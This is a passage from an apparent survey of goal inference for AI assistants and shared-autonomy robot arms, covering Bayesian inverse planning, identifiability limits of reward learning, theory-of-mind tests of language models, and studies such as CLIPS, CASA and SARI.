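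CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across the goals it has not ruled out. In one puzzle with two red doors, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and it chooses the one that leads to both of the gems she may want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and on 25 simulated household problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. They compared it with versions that used only words or only actions, with a "literal" assistant that carried out the instruction without considering the goal, and, on the puzzles, with OpenAI's GPT-4V. Plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26 percent longer.

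| Assistant | Probability given to true goal: puzzles | Probability given to true goal: household | Plan length: puzzles | Plan length: household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal (efficient version in puzzles) | n/a | n/a | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

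A probability of 1 was not possible because some problems had several plausible goals. The team also gave the puzzles to 100 people, who gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. Their average goal ratings correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93.

The plan lengths probably make CLIPS look somewhat better than it is, because they come from a simulated user who, unless the assistant was clearly not doing its part, followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The GPT-4V result is also weak evidence about current models, since that system is years old and saw only the last frame of each animation.

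### Why an assistant's own actions are not evidence

An assistant should update its belief about the person's goal using only the person's actions. The joint plan also gives probabilities for the assistant's actions, but a designer should leave these out of the update because the assistant chose those actions without knowing the goal. An outside observer watching two people cooperate should use both people's actions.

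Suppose the assistant waits for a turn because it is unsure what the person wants. Under goal X, which requires its help, the joint plan gives waiting a probability of 0.12. Under goal Y, which the person can reach alone, the probability is 0.88. If the assistant counts its own waiting as evidence of the person's goal, its belief in Y rises from 0.5 to 0.88 after one turn and to 0.98 after two. It then has less reason to help, even though the person has done nothing to justify the change.

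CLIPS avoids this by leaving the probability of its own action out of the update. It still accounts for the action's effect on the world. If it unlocks a door and the person walks through, her walking through is evidence of her goal, because she chose to do it. A cloned policy makes much the same mistake that CLIPS avoids when it misreads a lamp it dimmed itself.

### Goals proposed by language models

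CLIPS considers every goal on a list written by its designers, which works for four gems but not for everything a person might want to cook. Several newer systems use a language model to propose the goals and some form of inverse planning to weigh them. In an example from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), Carol has to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise party without knowing what food Alice likes. The system generates 20 hypotheses from information about their workplace and updates the probability of each one.

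*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the language model to estimate probabilities. The program prompts the model for possible goals and beliefs, discards the implausible ones, has the model estimate how likely each observed action would be under those that remain, and combines the estimates with Bayes' rule. On five sets of questions about what characters think and want, GPT-4o averaged 63.4 percent alone and 80.9 percent with this procedure. The researchers report that the language model sometimes generated irrelevant hypotheses, and that its probabilities could be inaccurate when several hypotheses were similar.

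Asking a model so many questions at every step is slow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead trained small language models to produce a list of goals with probabilities in one pass. The training data contained actions but no labels giving the person's goal, which avoids the labeling work that Patel and Chernova identified as a drawback of goal inference. If the model proposes goals g₁, g₂ and so on with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, its training score is

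Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | gᵢ) P(gᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first sum rewards the model for favoring goals that are plausible in advance and make the observed actions likely. The second part rewards it for spreading probability over several goals. For any fixed list of goals, the score is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule, so training teaches the model to approximate inverse planning without carrying out each step. Like behavioral cloning, this method learns from recorded actions, but it trains the model to infer the goals behind those actions instead of reproducing them.

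In simulated household tasks, an assistant using a trained four-billion-parameter model helped a simulated person finish 19.1 percent faster, compared with 2.3 percent for the same model before training and 17.7 percent for Google's much larger Gemini-3-Flash. The advantage depended heavily on considering several possible goals. A version that produced only one goal achieved a 10.3 percent speedup, and one trained without the reward for spreading probability achieved 5.2 percent. Removing the check on whether a goal was plausible in advance mattered less, lowering the speedup to 17.0 percent. Without that check, a model can score well by proposing a goal that includes every object in the house, because almost any action seems to serve it.

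In a simpler grid world, a trained model produced a speedup of 24.5 percent, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 produced none. Their guesses changed so often that the assistant kept changing direction and never picked anything up. When 12 people replaced the simulated householder, the speedup was 19.7 percent with the trained model and 23.4 percent with Gemini-3-Flash, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of that size.

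An assistant can also ask users about their goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes a cooking assistant called BALI. A language model proposes dishes that fit the cook's actions and a remark such as "I want a quick Italian dinner". BALI asks a question when its uncertainty about the dish exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and then falls. BALI chooses the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

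Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions with 30 recipes, without giving the robot a list of them. A robot that used only actions added an average of 11.75 unnecessary steps, and one that relied on dialogue added 13.44. BALI added 4.90 without asking questions and between 3.12 and 4.10 when it asked about two per session. Without questions, its leading guess was right 57.5 percent of the time, barely better than the dialogue system's 56.7 percent. With questions, it was right at least 75 percent of the time. When BALI was given the list of recipes, it added only 1.92 unnecessary steps, even without asking questions. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds.

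In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a joystick-controlled robot arm. As the scene changes, a language model keeps proposing new goals, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate. The program samples proposals until few are new. For instance, if two goals among 40 proposals have each come up only once, it estimates a 95 percent chance that the next proposal will repeat an earlier one, and stops. It then compares the person's joystick movement with the movement each goal would require, and raises the probability of the goals that match.

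The arm begins to help when one goal passes 0.8, and even then it contributes only a tenth of the motion, so the person can easily override it. The program caps every goal at 0.95, which makes it easier to recover from a wrong guess. If the joystick points away from what every proposed goal requires, the person gets full control back.

Twelve people tried the system, and 11 preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering without help. Participants completed tasks about as successfully and quickly as when they steered alone, but spent less time on the joystick. They also preferred it to a system that settled on one goal and took over the task, which one participant said "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". For tasks new to the arm, however, identifying the goal was not enough. Users had to steer through the whole first attempt, and the program used recordings of those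 attempts to write code that helped on later ones.

### What the designer must supply

Inverse planning needs a source of goals, a planner and a rationality level. Language models can supply the goals, but Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal that nobody has proposed. The goal that included every object in the house shows that the priors must also be chosen carefully.

The planner has to score actions under every candidate goal, including those the person doesn't have. Baker and colleagues gave their models the map and the penalty for each move, and CLIPS works from a formal description of its world. Fu and colleagues had a language model write the arm's movements as code, and used a straight line toward the object when the program couldn't determine how to help. A poor planner distorts the estimate of the person's goal, because a sensible action looks like a mistake if the planner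 doesn't account for the reason behind it.

The planner must also account for what the person knows. If the man with the walking frame hasn't heard about the builders, he will still turn left for his tea. A planner that assumes he knows the corridor is closed may treat that turn as evidence that he isn't heading for the kitchen.

Fu and colleagues used a fixed rationality level, while CLIPS considers a range of values. Baker and colleagues chose the values that best fit their participants' ratings, and these depended on which goals the model allowed. In the first maze experiment, the best value was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal and 2.0 for the model in which the goal could change. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as a slip, so it needed a less rational alien, while the other model could explain the same detour as a change of mind.

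## What behavior alone can reveal

In the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, the same detour could result from a slip or a change of mind. More generally, behavior narrows down a person's goal only when the observer assumes something about how that person turns goals into actions.

### Opposite wants, same behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits the source of a person's behavior into two hidden parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes the person's biases as well as their skill. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

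The man with the walking frame turns left toward the kitchen every morning. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit this behavior equally well:

| Planner | Reward | Forecast | Help that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Likes tea (R) | Turns left | Put the kettle on |
| Perverse: always picks what serves his wants worst | Dislikes tea (−R) | Turns left | Keep him out of the kitchen |
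| Fixed: produces his usual actions whatever the reward | None (0) | Turns left | No action is better than another |

Behavioral cloning produces the fixed planner with no reward, which describes behavior as pure habit. Because this planner ignores reward, it can fit any behavior and be paired with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann used this fact to prove that every reward function fits every policy.

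Noisy rationality allows both the sensible and perverse explanations of the same behavior. Its probabilities depend on the product βQ, so reversing the signs of both β and Q leaves them unchanged. A man who wants tea and has β = 2 turns left with probability 0.88, as does a man who dislikes tea just as strongly and has β = −2.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, including what the man would do in a blocked corridor or a different house. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then for any course of action it takes, there is some reward that fits the man's behavior and makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

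### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out perverse planners, even if they seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann used a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any planner-reward pair that fits the man's behavior yields his policy in one short step, running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The pure-habit pair is the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum. The perverse pair is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple.

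The realistic pair is probably longer than the pure-habit pair, because it has to specify which of the man's actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to reproduce that difference. This part of the argument is informal, and they label it a conjecture. The proofs also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer had the shortest code. Simplicity still failed to identify the right answer when the measure included running time as well as code length.

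Choosing the right pair requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly sensible behavior. Nobody can derive these from observation alone. Requiring β to be positive rules out the perverse planner. Noisy rationality as a whole also rules out pure habit, because it implies that a man with no wants would pick branches at random instead of turning left every day. As a result, a mistake he makes regularly looks like something he wants.

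The regret survey that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed for the smart pantry relies on the different assumption that people judge their own mistakes correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

People often agree about what others want, even though they face the same ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Their theorem therefore rules out inferring goals without any assumptions, but working systems don't attempt that. CLIPS and the other inverse planners assume that people are roughly rational, and their conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption.

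### What stays open when the planner is known

Even with the correct model of how a person plans, behavior can't distinguish some reward functions from each other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that, for a noisily rational person, indistinguishable reward functions differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution or a combination of the two.

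Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here Φ is an arbitrary score for each situation, and γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 per minute and Φ is 5 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else. The man then gains 4.5 points on entering the corridor and loses 5 on leaving it a minute later. From the bedroom, that later loss counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the two cancel and his choices stay the same. His behavior can't show whether he enjoys entering corridors and hates leaving them.

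S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the man finds someone else in the kitchen half the time, and can't know until he arrives. One reward function gives him 4 points either way, while another gives him 8 for an empty kitchen and 0 for an occupied one. Both average 4, so his trips don't reveal whether he minds company.

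*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that all the reward functions consistent with a noisily rational person's behavior rank every policy in the same order, provided that the environment and discount rate stay the same. The differences between these reward functions are harmless under those conditions.

But if a relative comes to stay and the kitchen is always occupied, a trip there is worth 4 points under one reward function and 0 under the other. If the garden is worth 2, an assistant that had learned the first function would guide him to the kitchen, and one that had learned the second would guide him to the garden. The corridor points also stop canceling if the assistant uses a different discount rate. At γ = 0.5, the loss on leaving counts for only 2.5, so walking through the corridor seems to bring a net gain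 of 2 points.

Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount rate or in the probabilities of an action's outcomes, however small, removes the guarantee. Some reward functions that fit the old behavior then disagree as much as possible about the new setting. This is a worst case, and a learned reward may still transfer well in practice. The result for changed probabilities also depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome, as it does for the man who dislikes company.

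Watching someone in several environments reduces the ambiguity. If the man also stayed in a house where the kitchen was always empty, his choices there would help show how much company matters to him. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, though the observer still has to know the planner.

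Villin and colleagues compared eight methods of learning from simulated experts. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations from ten small environments, then tested it in 1,000 new ones. The table gives results for five of the methods when the ten environments differed evenly from one another and when they differed unevenly, with some nearly redundant and others unusual. Each score is how far a method fell short of the best possible result in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

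| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Infers reward, chooses informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infers reward, takes environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infers reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Imitates experts from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Clones the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Cloning did better than reward inference when there was only one environment to learn from. In the evenly varied set, the variety of the demonstrations mattered more than the choice between imitation and reward inference. In the uneven set, reward inference had a clear lead only when the program could choose where to watch the expert. The tests also favored reward inference because the experts followed exactly the planner it assumed, and because it could plan afresh for each new environment while the imitators had to use one policy everywhere.

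In another test, the program often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach.

### Whether good predictors already contain goals

A predictor trained on sufficiently varied data may be more than the table of usual actions that the argument has assumed so far. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue goals. Any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to build one. The proof includes an algorithm for recovering the model from the agent's policy, and the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent improves or handles more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial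 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose their actions partly at random.

Similar reasoning might apply to user models. A program that has seen only one man's mornings can memorize that he turns left, but a program that has to forecast the movements of thousands of people in different homes would do better with an internal quantity that separates tea drinkers from gardeners, which it could combine with each floor plan. If it had such a quantity, the difference between habit prediction and goal inference would be a matter of degree, depending on how many of its forecasts used that quantity.

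This is a plausible extension, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The agents in the theorem are given their goals and must learn how the environment works, not what another person wants. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* also raises the concern that neural networks may solve such tests through shortcuts.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small comparison of several neural networks that predicted a simulated pedestrian's destination from earlier trips and part of the current one. The pedestrians chose among 24 places in six categories, such as food or classes, and sometimes wrongly believed that a place was closed. One network first had to estimate the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, and could use the earlier trips only through those estimates.

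The next test used patterns of false belief that were absent from training. Halfway through a trip, the network that had to use the estimates named the right destination 34 percent of the time. A network that learned from the same labels but could bypass the estimates managed 28 percent, and one without the labels managed 26 percent. In this case, ordinary prediction did not produce an equally useful goal model on its own. But the networks learned from only 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians, and the counterargument is about training on far more varied data.

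Researchers could also look inside a system. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She calls, which ends the hand. If her cards lead her to expect a win, she probably wants the money. If Bob's confidence leads her to expect a loss, she may want to flatter him. Her action is the same either way, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish the two motives. This works only if the observer knows what each step represents, which is hard to establish for a brain or a neural network.

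A check that needs less access compares a system's inferences about wants with its own predictions of actions. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues applied this check to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025), and Muchovej, Royka and colleagues reported further results in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026). In their scenario, a man stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The man has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the fruits.

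The researchers asked GPT-4o which container a man would choose in all 243 combinations. A model that combined wants, beliefs and distance fit its answers better than simpler models did. They then reversed the task and asked it to infer what the man likes from what he did and believed.

Bayes' rule determines what a system should infer from behavior if its inferences are consistent with its predictions. Suppose a system predicts that a man who likes only oranges would cross the room with probability 0.9, and a man who likes both fruits with probability 0.1. If these are the only possibilities and equally likely at first, then seeing a man cross should raise the probability that he likes only oranges from 0.5 to 0.9. GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with those its own predictions implied. In an equivalent story about choosing between films that start in 5 or 90 minutes, the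 correlation was 0.57 for wants, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for the two together.

GPT-4o did better on a more lenient check, which tested whether the wants and beliefs it inferred would lead it to predict the action it had been explaining. In the film story, they did so 81 to 89 percent of the time. The check is more lenient because there were only two actions, and many combinations of wants and beliefs lead to each. GPT-4o's inferences about wants had a correlation of only 0.18 between the fruit and film stories, compared with 0.78 for beliefs.

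These results are evidence against a single, consistent model of wants in GPT-4o. They fit the AutoToM finding that the same model answered more questions correctly when a separate program did the inverse planning. But the researchers tested only one version, from May 2024, and newer models have far surpassed it. Inconsistent answers also don't prove that a network has no representation of goals, since it might use one for some questions and not for others.

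### Changing the value or blocking the route

A more practical test for an assistant is modeled on outcome devaluation in animals. The assistant learns the man's morning routine. The tester then tells it that tea has started to make him ill, without showing it any new behavior. An assistant that uses his goal should leave the kettle off the next morning, while one that copies his routine will keep switching it on until enough new mornings have changed its forecast. The tester can also tell the assistant that builders have closed the corridor, his usual route, and see whether it opens the living-room door instead.

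The change has to be new to the system, which could otherwise pass the test by looking up the answer in a large enough table of past cases. An irrelevant change, such as fresh paint in the corridor, should make no difference. If it does, the system may be reacting to anything unusual. The tester should also ask the system to help the man rather than predict what he will do. If he still walks to the kitchen out of habit, predicting a left turn would be correct, even though the helpful action is to leave the kettle off.

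An assistant can also fail for other reasons. It may not have understood the news, just as some of the students tested by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues seemed not to have registered that gold had become costly. A pass shows that the assistant's action depends on an outcome, but not that the assistant has every part of the goal right. An assistant that responds correctly to news about tea may still be wrong about whether the man likes company. The test also can't distinguish a sensible planner from a perverse one, because reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same action, even after the change.

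Doering and colleagues ran a version of this test by editing their network's estimates. Halfway through a trip, they replaced the estimated preferences with a preference for a different category of place. The predicted probability of that category rose by 0.34 on average, or by about 0.15 with a less extreme replacement. When they edited the estimated beliefs to mark the pedestrian's actual destination as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. The network used its estimates of wants much more than its estimates of beliefs.

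The simulated pedestrians also chose again after being put in the same altered states. The network's top prediction matched the new choice in 6 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the edit and the setting. The new choice was among its top five predictions in 33 to 47 percent of cases, which was better than chance. A system can thus respond in the right direction when a goal changes and still be poor at predicting what the person will do. Editing an estimate also does not show whether the network would have revised it after receiving the new information.

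### Why accuracy on recordings is not enough

Doering's network relied little on the belief estimates, but its accuracy would not have revealed this. A version trained without those estimates had an accuracy within one percentage point of the full network's.

Ho, Saxe and Cushman argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that people model minds to change what others do as well as to predict it, which is a more general reason to look beyond accuracy. In their example, Harold buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north just from knowing that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck, without a theory of how his beliefs and wants produce his actions.

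Grace does need one if she wants to help Harold find the truck. He uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his use of it predicts that he will go south. But if Grace persuades him to use that door today, he will turn north once outside, because he still believes the truck is to the north. Telling him to look out of the south window will work, because he will see the truck and change his mind.

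Suppose that over 50 recorded lunches, Harold used the south door and went south on 20 days, and did neither on the other 30. A rule that predicts his destination from the door is right all 50 times, and so is a model in which his belief about the truck determines both the door and the destination. Another 500 lunches like these would not distinguish between them. Their predictions differ only when something other than his belief sends him through the south door, as an assistant acting on the rule would.

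Some useful actions also look irrelevant in a recording. Grace may want to get Harold to the truck without revealing its location to their colleague Luke. She could say that someone is giving away T-shirts in the south lot, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke doesn't. Her remark would look irrelevant to lunch because no past lunch connects T-shirts with Lebanese food.

Live trials on familiar tasks can be misleading too. Ho and colleagues point out that Grace might learn to repeat a phrase because it makes Harold smile, without any model of why he smiles. An assistant could similarly learn to put the kettle on because the man thanks it. It would do well until he gave up tea. Ho and colleagues expect people to rely on such shortcuts for much of everyday life, since planning with a model of someone's mind takes more effort. They expect people to need the model mainly when a goal or situation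 is new.

A recording can still provide a test if circumstances changed partway through. Doering and colleagues suggest using transport disruptions with known announcement times. If travelers change their routes only after the announcement, a model that represents their beliefs should change its predictions at that moment too.

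## New tasks in shared autonomy

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine control one device together. The machine's estimate of what the person wants changes how the device moves, the person reacts, and the machine bases its next estimate on that reaction. Unlike recordings, studies of shared autonomy therefore provide a closed-loop evaluation, in which the system's actions change what happens next.

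The device is often a robot arm on a wheelchair. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) reports that nearly a million American adults with physical disabilities need help with eating. An arm could let some of them eat without a caregiver, but it may have seven joints while a joystick moves in only two dimensions, so users have to keep pressing a button to change what the joystick controls. If the system correctly inferred which piece of food the user wanted, it could do much of this work. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) cites surveys in which disabled adults who operate such arms preferred sharing control to full manual control or full automation.

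### Predicting one goal, then blending

Dragan and Srinivasa developed the standard method, known as predict-then-blend, in work published in 2013. The robot picks the most probable goal from a list, works out how it would move toward that goal, and mixes this movement with the user's command:

a = c·a_R + (1 − c)·a_H.

Here a_H is the movement the user commands, a_R is the robot's own choice, and c is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. The share rises with the robot's confidence. In the version tested in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), confidence depends on the distance to the nearest target and is zero beyond a cutoff. With a cutoff of 40 centimeters, confidence would be 0.75 at 10 centimeters.

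*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes two drawbacks of predict-then-blend systems. First, blending two good movements can produce a bad one. If the user steers to the left of a vase and the robot steers to the right, the arm may hit the vase. Second, help arrives late when several goals are close together. When people used an arm to spear a bite of food from a plate, the system helped for only 31 percent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start. By then, users had already done the slowest part, which was turning the fork and bringing it near the plate.

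### Helping toward several goals at once

The robot could have turned the fork without knowing which bite the user wanted, since every bite required it. Javdani and colleagues built a system that looks for such actions. It scores each possible movement a by its expected remaining cost:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a, u).

The belief b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the arm's position and u is the user's command. Q_g estimates the remaining cost if the arm makes this movement and then acts as well as possible for goal g. Lower values of Q are better here, but higher values were better in the earlier inverse planning examples.

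Suppose a cup and a glass stand side by side, some distance in front of the arm. Moving straight toward the cup would leave 4 seconds of work if the user wants the cup and 8 if she wants the glass. Moving toward the glass would reverse these times, and moving forward between them would leave 5 seconds either way. When the goals are equally likely, moving toward either object leaves an expected 6 seconds, so the arm moves forward. It turns toward the cup once the cup's probability passes 75 percent, the point at which turning also leaves an expected 5 seconds (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5).

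Hindsight optimization gets its name from calculating each Q_g as if the robot will know the true goal from the next step onward, a simplification that makes the calculation fast enough for live control. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user keeps supplying information anyway. They also penalize the robot for departing from her command and, as in CLIPS, don't use the robot's own actions as evidence of her goal.

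Their 2015 study compared the new method, hindsight optimization, with predict-then-blend. Both systems used the same goal predictor and differed only in how they used its predictions. Ten people with experience in robotics used each system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimization, and both differences were statistically significant.

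Yet the participants leaned toward blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9, although with ten people this could have been chance. They felt more in control with blending, and one participant who admitted to being faster with the new method disliked feeling that the arm acted on its own. Some who preferred the new method let the arm move mostly by itself and only nudged it toward the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against it.

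In the 2017 paper, Javdani and colleagues reported that users did prefer hindsight optimization for the harder feeding task, with no significant difference for the simpler grasping task. People may be more willing to give up control when steering is tedious.

### When the goal is not on the list

Both methods choose among goals that a designer has listed in advance. Suppose the list contains a notepad and a tape measure, and the user wants to open a drawer near the notepad. Each of her joystick movements might have a probability of 0.02 if she wanted the notepad and 0.01 if she wanted the tape. Neither goal explains her movements well. But Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the two goals to add up to 1, so the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants the notepad rises to 0.67 after one movement, 0.97 after five and 0.999 after ten, even though she wants the drawer.

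*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated arm that followed an efficient path to a goal missing from its list. The belief in one of the listed goals quickly went to 1. A system that set its share of control by that belief would have left the user with no control.

Jonnavittula and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a physical robot arm and a drawer. A predict-then-blend system whose list of goals contained only the notepad and the tape inferred from the user's first movements that she wanted the notepad. When she turned toward the drawer, the robot kept pulling toward the notepad, and the arm got stuck between her commands and the system's. Trying again would not have helped, because the system had no way to add the drawer to its list.

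A designer could add "something else" to the list, but would then have to specify how a person who wants something else is likely to move. Jeon and colleagues tried a different way to keep users from getting trapped at the wrong goal. Their system learns what each joystick movement should mean, and its training rewards it for always leaving a movement toward each listed goal. This lets a user recover from a wrong guess, but it doesn't add goals missing from the list.

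### Detecting that no goal fits

Zurek and colleagues built Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy, or CASA, to recognize when every listed goal is a poor explanation. CASA estimates a separate rationality level β for each goal:

β̂ = tk / (2(λ + E)).

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of directions in which the user can command movement, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite. E is the cost of the user's path minus the lowest possible cost of reaching that goal from the start. The user's share of control is 1/β̂, capped at 1.

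For example, let t = 20, k = 3 and λ = 1. If the extra cost is 5, β̂ is 30/6 = 5, so the user keeps 20 percent of the control. If the extra cost is 59, β̂ is 0.5 and she keeps all of it. In the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, a model that lacked the right explanation for a detour needed a lower rationality level to fit it. CASA uses this effect as a warning sign, because a person who seems irrational under every listed goal probably has another one.

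When CASA finds no good explanation, it can ask for demonstrations, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a cost function from them, and add the result to its list. The new entry can be a skill, such as pouring, as well as a place to reach.

Eleven people tested CASA with a keyboard and a simulated arm, since the pandemic ruled out a real one. Their tasks involved a known goal, an unknown goal and an unknown skill. The unknown skill was pouring from a cup at a place the robot didn't know about. Each result below compares CASA with steering without help.

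| Task | Predict-then-blend | CASA before demonstrations | CASA after five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Less effort and error | Less effort and error | n/a |
| Unknown goal | Worse | About the same | Less effort, no gain in accuracy |
| Unknown skill | Worse | About the same | Less effort, more efficient movement |

The entries for predict-then-blend on the unknown tasks summarize effort and error. In the pouring task, blending looked better than the alternatives on another measure, the efficiency of the arm's movement, probably because it steered people smoothly to the wrong place and kept them from pouring at all.

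CASA can misclassify an extremely clumsy user who wants a known goal as a skilled user who wants a new one.

### Learning tasks from repetition

SARI (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction) builds on the observation that people repeat important tasks, such as opening the fridge. It needs no list of goals. One neural network condenses the user's joystick commands so far into a few numbers that can distinguish tasks. A second network uses those numbers and the robot arm's state to predict the user's next command. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions match past commands. A third network, trained to tell real recordings of past interactions from artificially distorted ones, estimates how closely the current movement resembles the real recordings, and this estimate sets the robot's share of control.

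This is behavioral cloning with an added step that recognizes the current task, so it can avoid mixing tasks together, the mistake that gave the lamp a useless average brightness. Jonnavittula and colleagues compared SARI with an imitation method that lacked this step, using a simulated user and three objects. Both methods learned from the same demonstrations, and SARI finished closer to the intended object.

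Ten people then used SARI with a real robot arm. The researchers gave SARI recordings of earlier reaches for a notepad and a roll of tape, and it copied those movements. They gave a Bayesian predict-then-blend system the locations of the two objects, and it inferred which one the user wanted. With these known goals, both systems reduced users' effort compared with unaided steering, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

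The participants also taught SARI to reach for a cup and open a drawer, repeating each task nine times. At first they had to steer all the way. After six repetitions, SARI had significantly reduced the effort of opening the drawer, and learning the new tasks did not noticeably worsen its help with the old ones. The study did not measure the Bayesian system on these tasks, so the deadlock at the drawer is an illustration with no measured failure rate.

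A second study with ten other people compared SARI with CASA, using tasks such as pouring soup and stirring a pan. On a task that neither system had learned, CASA should have returned control to the person. Instead, its average share of control was close to the 60 percent maximum the researchers allowed, and people took longer than they did without help. SARI detected that the task was new and interfered much less. It also helped more with known tasks, and nine of the ten participants preferred it.

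CASA's poor result seems to conflict with the study by Zurek and colleagues. The robot's original goals in that study were simple locations, whereas in the SARI study CASA had to infer cost functions for skills from demonstrations. This took over eight hours per model, compared with less than ten minutes for SARI. Jonnavittula and colleagues also built their own version of CASA, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison still shows that a system designed to detect unfamiliar goals can miss them if its models of familiar ones are poor.

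SARI is most vulnerable when a new goal is close to an old one. Suppose a cup has always stood in one place, and the user now wants a bowl 10 centimeters away. If SARI wrongly classifies this as the old task and takes 60 percent of the control, the user's pull toward the bowl and the robot's pull toward the cup can balance 6 centimeters from the bowl. In tests with simulated users, the error in such cases was smaller than this bound. When the new goal is farther away, the movement is less similar to earlier ones, and SARI returns control to the user.

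Learning more tasks can also lead a system to confuse them. SARI's accuracy stayed roughly constant as a simulated user taught it up to 20 locations, but its performance fell as the number of skills rose to eight. Pushing a bowl and stabbing a piece of fruit can bring the robot arm to the same position, and the correct next movement depends on which one the user is doing.

### A copilot without a goal list

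In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) also used no list of goals, but trained their system on rewards instead of imitation. Their "copilot" receives the vehicle's state and the user's command, and learns to estimate the future reward from each action. Part of the reward is the same for everyone, such as a penalty for flying too fast. The rest depends on whether the attempt achieved what the user wanted.

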